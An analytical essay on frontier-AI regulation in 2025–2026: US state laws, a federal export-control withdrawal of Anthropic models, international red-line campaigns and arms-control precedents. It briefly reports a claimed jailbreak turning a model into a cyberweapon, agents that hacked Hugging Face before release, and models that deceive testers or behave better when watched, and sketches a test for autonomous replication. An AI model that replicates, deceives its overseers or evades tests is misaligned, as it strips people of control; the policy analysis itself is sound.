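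Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also argued that rules should depend on where a system is deployed. The bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he thought it would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He did not say that California should leave the matter to Washington or wait for a catastrophe.

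His point about size was partly right. The bill would have let a state agency revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the law would no longer cover the resulting model, even though the model would be just as capable.

Newsom's argument about deployment is weaker for the harms in the bill than for a system that sorts job applications or reads X-rays, where the danger depends on what the operator does with the output. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent can ask a general chatbot on a laptop at home, which no regulator would list as a high-risk setting. His objection to the burden on harmless products was stronger, since the audits and protocols would have applied to every covered model, even if its developer only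 used it to summarise emails.

Newsom had signed bills against deceptive election deepfakes earlier the same month. He was willing to ban a harmful use of AI despite the large technology companies in his state, but not to let a court decide whether one of those companies could release its main product.

### New York's ban and its repeal

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The act counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment. Fines could reach $10 million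 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amendment replaced the whole text with a version that omits the ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the ban may have been in force for a few days in March, but nobody appears to have enforced it.

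The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still contains one condition for running a frontier model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one in New York without filing a statement of its addresses, owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A developer can meet this registration requirement no matter how dangerous its model is.

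### Disclosure in place of prohibition

New York's new text closely follows California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after his veto. In the meantime, he had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they test for and address catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns.

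Suppose a developer finds that 40 out of 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with its new model, compared with 10 out of 100 without it. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have argued in court that releasing the model was an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, the developer can release the model if its own framework allows this and the developer describes the risk honestly. If the framework forbids the release, the developer can change it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

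| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | If risk is unreasonable | If risk is unreasonable | None based on risk | None |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties apply to | Developers of covered models | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
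| Outside audit | Annual | None | None | None |
| Maximum first fine | 10% of training cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Status | Vetoed | Repealed | Takes effect January 2027 | In force |

Disclosure can still restrain a company. If a developer publishes alarming test results, journalists, insurers and customers may ask why it is releasing the model, and lying about the results is illegal. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so officials can learn about a dangerous model that the public has never seen. But a fine of $1 million is trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, and the legislature lets the company decide which risks are too great.

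Both states also made exceptions for the federal government. New York's amended law excludes the lawful activity of federal agencies from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a model does not create such a risk by helping the armed forces kill people lawfully.

### Texas bans purposes

Texas banned certain uses of AI but never tried to bar dangerous models. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system intending to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. It also forbids systems whose sole purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. State agencies may not score citizens by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and the act limits their use of biometric data to identify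 people.

The Texas act applies to developers as well as users, but whether a system is illegal depends on intent. A company that releases a general image generator without filters does not break the act's ban on abuse material, because producing such material is not the generator's sole purpose. The EU's 2026 ban on sexual imagery would probably cover the same generator, because it applies to systems without adequate safeguards. Texas also gives most violators 60 days to correct the problem before they face a fine.

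These prohibitions required very little of Texas companies or agencies. Discrimination and child abuse material were already illegal, and the state had no known plan for a general social score. As in Europe, legislators found it easier to ban a bad purpose than to decide which capable models are too dangerous to release.

### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told his advisers to seek a federal law overriding state ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress does not appear to have passed an overriding law by early December 2026, so SB 53 has remained in force.

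The pressure may have had more effect in New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month. The administration had complained of a "patchwork" of state rules, and that complaint is weaker if two large states have nearly identical laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a last-minute effort to bring the act closer to California's law. But industry groups had opposed the deployment ban for months, and copying California would have appealed to Hochul even without federal pressure, so the timing alone does not show that this pressure caused the ban's removal.

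### The executive order of 2 June

The administration became more interested in controlling models after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump delayed an executive order on the subject in May, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June.

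The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help choose those partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

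The order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer can skip the tests without breaking any rule, and cooperating does not give it the right to release its model on day 31. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

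### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that both models were now subject to export controls, which applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). American citizens could in theory have kept access. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and some of its own researchers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

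The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the controls. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. He said the government imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company understood that somebody had asked Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known ones. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic said that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

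Outsiders have suggested other motives. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the order as a continuation of the feud over military contracts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* takes this view and doubts that officials were seriously frightened by the model. Hegseth's public celebration of the order supports that suspicion, as does the complaint by EFF, a digital-rights group, that the government left models with similar hacking abilities uncontrolled. However, the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which a feud with Anthropic does not explain.

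Commerce eased the controls in two steps. About two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and that Anthropic's foreign employees could work with it again (Tech Policy Press). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)), and customers regained access the next day.

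### The legal basis

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which rest on a 2018 law. These regulations cover technical information as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

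Whether the regulations reach a chatbot depends on what the government says Anthropic was exporting:

- **The weights**, the numbers that make up the trained model, are the easiest to classify as technology. But customers never receive them, because the model runs on servers under Anthropic's control. Controlling the weights would mainly have kept foreign employees away from the model, including some of those needed to repair it.
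- **Dangerous answers**, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled information. This would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute.
- **Access to the running model** is the hardest to fit into the law. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not go that far.

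No court has ruled on the question, because Anthropic complied with the order and the government lifted it within three weeks. A challenge would have been difficult anyway. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, though companies can still bring constitutional claims.

According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule.

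### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. The company said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

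Conner argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single one did. A competitor had just lost its best products overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

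The description fits OpenAI's behavior better than it fits the law. A real licensing authority publishes its criteria, gives reasons and usually allows appeals. Here a developer could legally have ignored the request, but it would have had to guess whether Commerce would send it a letter too. Just Security argues that the president could not have created a compulsory permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. A request backed by a recent example avoids that legal risk because a company that complies has no order to challenge.

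### Power over companies and limits on the state

The June withdrawal is the clearest case so far of a government removing a frontier model from the market because of its capabilities. It shows that a state can have a hosted model switched off within hours, and that even an administration hostile to AI regulation will do this when it is worried or angry enough. Advocates of system-based prohibitions can fairly cite it as evidence that such bans are practical, at least for models that run on the developer's own servers.

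Anthropic's customers lost access for 19 days, but the government remained free to use, build and buy whatever it wanted. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 June, a week before the letter, Trump signed a memorandum directing national-security agencies and industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An international red line would require governments to give up some of that freedom.

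A rule also restricts the officials who apply it. Suppose a statute bars the release of any model that breaks into more than 60 of 100 test networks, and two companies each have a model that breaks into 80. Neither model can be released, even if the president prefers one company. Under a discretionary power, the Commerce Department can write to one company and not the other. Conner warns that a president could use this discretion to favour a firm in which his family had invested.

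Other governments would also find a discretionary order hard to rely on. If the United States promised China that it would keep a certain kind of model off the market, China would want to know that the ban would last, and Lutnick ended this one with a letter. The order was also an export control that restricted foreigners. Americans would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell the two groups apart. The Chinese government probably saw the order as more like the chip restrictions than like American self-restraint.

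Some developers would accept a proper statute. Days before the June letter, Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, as long as the law protects companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. SB 1047 would have given California's courts a similar power. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. He cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts, but Congress does not appear to have passed either.

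## The campaign for red lines on AI capabilities and how governments have answered

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could lift the restrictions on Anthropic's models by letter because no rule defined when a model was too dangerous. Scientists had proposed such rules two years earlier. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, met in Beijing, where 24 experts signed a list of five red lines. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, the signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

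### Five lines from Beijing

Under the IDAIS statement, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
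- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattack and deception forbid an ability, while the one on power-seeking forbids conduct. A model that could copy itself would cross the replication line even if it never did so, but a model that could amass money and computers would not cross the power-seeking line unless it did. The line on deception protects the others, because a model that can fool its testers could pass every other test.

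The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists also presented the lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials expressed enthusiasm, which did not commit China to any action.

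### The Global Call and its precedents

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presented the idea to politicians in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. Some signatories work for companies that the red lines would restrict, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

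The signatories want governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers hope for a more modest result by then, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

The campaign endorses no particular line but offers examples of two kinds. Six forbid uses, including AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and undisclosed impersonation of humans. Four concern what systems can do:

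- attack critical infrastructure, if the developer releases them without controls;
- help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation;
- keep running after humans have lost control and tried to stop them.

Governments have backed red lines on uses of AI much more than red lines on AI capabilities. For nuclear launches, the organisers cite the American–Chinese position, and for surveillance, the UNESCO recommendation. For replication, they cite a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, and for shutdown, a set of guidelines that experts and civil-society groups supported in 2018. For weapons, they do cite the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but those treaties forbid states to make the weapons and do not regulate AI models.

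The organisers also overstate the nuclear precedent. Their example of a red line would keep AI out of both nuclear launches and "critical command-and-control decisions", and they say the United States and China have already agreed to this principle. But the sentence the two countries agreed to in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Turning the replication line into a rule

To enforce a ban on autonomous replication, a regulator would need a definition, a test, a threshold, someone to run the test and a consequence for failing it.

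The definition of replication has to separate ordinary work, such as an agent opening ten more sessions of its own model on its developer's servers to finish a job faster, from what the scientists feared, such as an agent sending its weights to a server it has rented with stolen money. One workable definition is that a model replicates when it starts a working copy of itself on a computer that no responsible person has approved for that purpose.

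Regulators would also have to choose between banning the ability to self-copy and banning the act. A model that is good at administering servers can probably copy any file, including its own weights. If the developer has published the weights, the model does not need to steal them. A ban on the ability could therefore outlaw most capable downloadable models, while a similar model on a well-guarded private network might pass. A ban on the act would apply only to models that copy themselves without permission, but testers would have to predict how a model will behave.

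An examiner could run the test in a sealed imitation of the internet, with servers to rent and a bank account. To replicate, the agent would have to obtain its weights, rent a server, install the copy and keep it running when an administrator tries to remove it. The examiner could tell the agent to spread, to test whether it can, and separately give it an ordinary task that extra copies would make easier, to test whether it spreads unasked. If the agent succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time, it completes all four in about 41% of attempts. Given three attempts, it succeeds at least once about 79% of the time, so the rule must specify how many attempts the agent gets.

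If the threshold allows unapproved copying in at most one in 1,000 ordinary tasks, the examiner needs about 3,000 runs without a single case to be 95% confident that a model meets it. Even this limit may be too loose, because it permits 1,000 unapproved copies a day if customers run a million such tasks daily. A limit of one in a million would require about three million clean runs, which would be expensive but perhaps affordable for a frontier developer. More runs would not help, though, if the model can recognise the imitation internet as a test and behaves better there.

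The developer knows the model best but wants to release it. A government institute is more independent, but China would hardly accept an American institute's assurance about an American model, or the reverse. The campaign's organisers suggest an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Its inspectors would need access to models that companies and governments guard closely.

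A rule on replication would have to apply during development as well as ban the release of models that fail the test, because a model can escape before release, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did. The rule could, for instance, make the developer keep a failed model on an isolated network until it passes. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the model must be tested before then, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

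### What ministers and companies promised in Seoul

Governments came closest to the Beijing list ten weeks after that meeting. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Saudi Arabia, and a representative of the EU recognised two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, including through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

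The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", but they did not forbid anything. They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no common thresholds. Such thresholds would still have let a developer build a model above them and add safeguards, so they would have been closer to the EU's duties for the largest models than to a ban.

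Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised more in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Unlike most limits that governments have accepted, this promise covers building a model as well as using it. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. A company may also change its approach if it explains why in public.

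The Global Call's organisers credit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with starting to put red lines on behaviour into practice through their safety frameworks. They quote OpenAI's rule that, for models with a critical level of cyber ability, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. OpenAI decides what is adequate and therefore when the halt ends.

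Anthropic's original policy was stricter as written. It defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a new version that dropped the pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

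Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the company's models than before. But the change is hard to reconcile with the company's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain.

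Anthropic released the new policy on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses of Claude. The company gave up its strictest limit on capability but kept two limits on use, although refusing the Pentagon's terms put its government business at risk. A pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers, not just some customers. Governments considering limits on frontier AI face a similar choice, but their rivals are other states.

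### The 2026 deadline

The campaign's organisers suggested several steps that governments and the United Nations could take before the end of 2026.

| Suggested step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A UN scientific panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | It published one on the risks of misaligned AI agents |
| States endorse the first red lines at the India summit in February | No known endorsement |
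| The UN's AI dialogue in July sets out clear red lines | The dialogue met, but no agreed list appears to have followed |
| A resolution or ministerial statement opens the way to negotiations | None so far |

The campaign held a workshop alongside the summit in India, but the organisers mention no commitment by governments there in their account of the campaign's progress. The UN dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies and researchers, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The dialogue's next session is in May 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

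Support for rules grew in September, after the summer's incidents. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification, and asked the governments that host AI companies to agree on common limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Two weeks later, national leaders issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

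More than 27 heads of state and government had signed by 24 September, but the United States and China were not part of the initiative when it launched, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out. The signatories could make testing a condition of selling models in their countries, but they have much less power over what American and Chinese companies build at home.

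On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump made the same objection to the General Assembly that week.

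The companies' leaders were more receptive. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which resembles the burden of proof in the Beijing statement. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The 1975 convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any means, so such a ban would probably be easy to negotiate but would add little unless it also restricted the models that could help terrorists.

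*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to alert one another to serious incidents. The test results and alerts could supply some of the evidence that a red line needs, but a pledge to test a model does not determine what happens if the model fails.

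At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). That timetable runs past the campaign's deadline of the end of 2026. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on those baselines, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

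### Vague lines, unreliable tests and defectors

The Global Call can be criticised for leaving its red lines undefined. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should define them together, and that participants in all six of their workshops, held in five countries, independently identified the same six areas of risk. This agreement is useful for setting an agenda, but naming a risk such as "loss of control" does not specify what to prohibit. People who attend workshops on red lines are also more likely than most officials to agree about which risks are unacceptable.

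The campaign's organisers and an allied group have since made a more specific request. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, until developers can do it safely. The groups want a common threshold that independent experts verify, because companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They did not propose a figure for the threshold.

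Precise lines can go out of date while governments negotiate. One of the Global Call's examples would stop the uncontrolled release of agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A regulator could measure this: if an agent typically needs two days to exploit a flaw and companies need 30 to fix it, the agent has crossed the line. But the Beijing scientists wanted tests ready before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing a line, and after the summer's incidents it is probably too late for that in cybersecurity.

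Because tests are unreliable, the campaign wants independent auditors who can choose what to examine and publish what they find. This would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but it would not stop a model from behaving differently under test. The Beijing statement offers some protection by requiring developers to prove that their models are safe, so an inconclusive test would count against the model. But if no developer can provide convincing evidence, this rule would halt the release of all frontier models. PauseAI, which wants such a halt, signed the Global Call, but the call's organisers promise that red lines will allow "safe innovation to continue". Governments would need to know whether they were accepting a halt or limits that let development continue.

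The objection that probably matters most to governments is that a state or company that ignores the lines could overtake those that respect them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning its pause. The campaign replies that the rules must therefore be international, and that even rival states share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. The Beijing proposal on market access would also give companies a reason to comply. For example, a developer that earns 30% of its revenue in countries that enforce the lines would rather accept a compliance cost of 10% than lose those customers. But the threat of losing market access would not deter a government building a model for its own intelligence agencies, because it has no foreign sales to lose.

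The temptation to defect also depends on the red line. No government gains much from a model that spreads to other people's computers without permission, so a ban on uncontrolled replication might hold even between rivals. A model that can break into foreign networks is valuable to the state that controls it. Self-improvement may be even more tempting, because whoever achieves it first could pull ahead in every other capability. Yet the Beijing scientists covered self-improvement and replication with the same red line.

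## How bans on using a weapon became bans on having it

Governments have mostly refused to limit what frontier models can do, but bans on some uses of AI might make them more willing to accept such limits later. The best historical support for this hope comes from chemical and biological weapons. Governments promised in 1925 not to use them in war, then agreed to give up biological weapons altogether in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Limits on using landmines became a ban on having them more quickly, but the ban on blinding lasers still covers only use and transfer.

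| Weapon | First modern limit on use | Ban on possession | Inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1925 | 1972 | No | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Chemical | 1925, after earlier rules failed | 1993 | Yes | Syria joined and went on using gas |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | None | No | Production is still lawful |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1980 | 1997 | No | The United States, Russia and China never joined |

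### A promise not to strike first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 began as a US proposal, made at a conference on arms exports, that governments stop exporting poison gas for war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) describes two objections that would be familiar to AI negotiators. Many of the chemicals also had industrial uses, and delegates had no good way to tell a legitimate shipment from a military one. An export ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one.

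The delegates settled for a ban on use. They borrowed wording from a 1922 treaty that never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. Poland asked them to add bacteriological warfare, and the American delegate agreed immediately, although he had no instructions on the subject.

The Geneva Protocol let governments go on developing, making and storing chemical and biological weapons. It applied only between its members, and many of them reserved the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy or its allies used gas first. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains that these reservations turned it into an agreement not to use the weapons first. It provided for no inspections and did not cover civil wars.

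A government that relied on retaliation also had a reason to keep a stockpile. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks of gas but did not use them on each other's armies. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents that could not retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than law does. If so, the ban on using gas held partly because governments kept stockpiles that a ban on possession would have to remove.

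### Why the owners gave them up

States banned the possession of biological weapons before that of chemical weapons because armies valued biological weapons less. A disease takes days to disable soldiers, and it may spread to the attacker's own side. In 1968, Britain proposed that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which made agreement easier. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling them.

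A right to retaliate with a weapon made no sense for a state that had promised never to own it. Ireland withdrew its reservations to the Geneva Protocol in February 1972, according to the United Nations' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1972), and most other governments with reservations have since withdrawn theirs.

Chemical weapons were harder to give up because even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks and heavy clothing, which slows them down and makes their aim worse. But well-equipped armies could protect themselves, and old stockpiles were becoming a burden. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the destruction of the country's ageing chemical munitions, though it also allowed production of a newer type. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.

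Inspection also became more practical. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspectors on its territory, but in 1987 it accepted the principle of compulsory inspections at short notice. Governments then held trial inspections at chemical plants to work out what inspectors needed to see and how companies could protect their trade secrets.

The 1925 protocol did not stop Iraq from using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, or from killing thousands of Kurdish civilians with them in Halabja in 1988. Zanders notes, however, that it gave the United Nations a legal basis for investigating the attacks. The war increased support for a complete ban, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation once a convention took effect.

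The two largest owners had therefore already decided to dispose of most of their chemical weapons when they signed the 1993 convention. It required less change from them than its text suggests, although they made a real concession by letting foreign inspectors into their factories and depots.

### One ban with inspectors and one without

The biological convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale. After signing, it expanded its programme and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Other governments could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the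 programme's existence in 1992. The United States had meanwhile destroyed its own biological weapons.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their stocks and factories, and an international organisation inspects them. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, though the United States did not finish destroying its stock until 2023. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but continued to use gas in its civil war. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have failed to restrain rogue regimes and terrorists.

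Such inspections are also rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major agreements since 1945, outside nuclear arms control, that required verification. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the other, on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed.

### Possession still depends on purpose

Both conventions define a weapon partly by what its owner intends to do with it. A water company may store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army may not put it in a shell. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Without it, the conventions would have outlawed much of the chemical industry and medical research. Zanders traces the criterion to the questions about industrial chemicals that delegates could not answer in 1925.

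The bans on possession are therefore a weaker precedent for limits on frontier models than they first appear. A similar AI treaty would forbid an army from training a model to design nerve agents, but it would probably allow a general model with the same ability if the developer built it for chemists and students.

The conventions also limit quantities. A laboratory that studies protection against sarin may need a few grams, but it would find it hard to justify several tonnes. The chemical convention allows each country a combined total of no more than one tonne of sarin and other listed chemicals that have hardly any peaceful use. A limit on quantity would mean little for software, because anyone with one copy of a model can make many more.

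### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers just before armies began to field them. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser that it said could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away.

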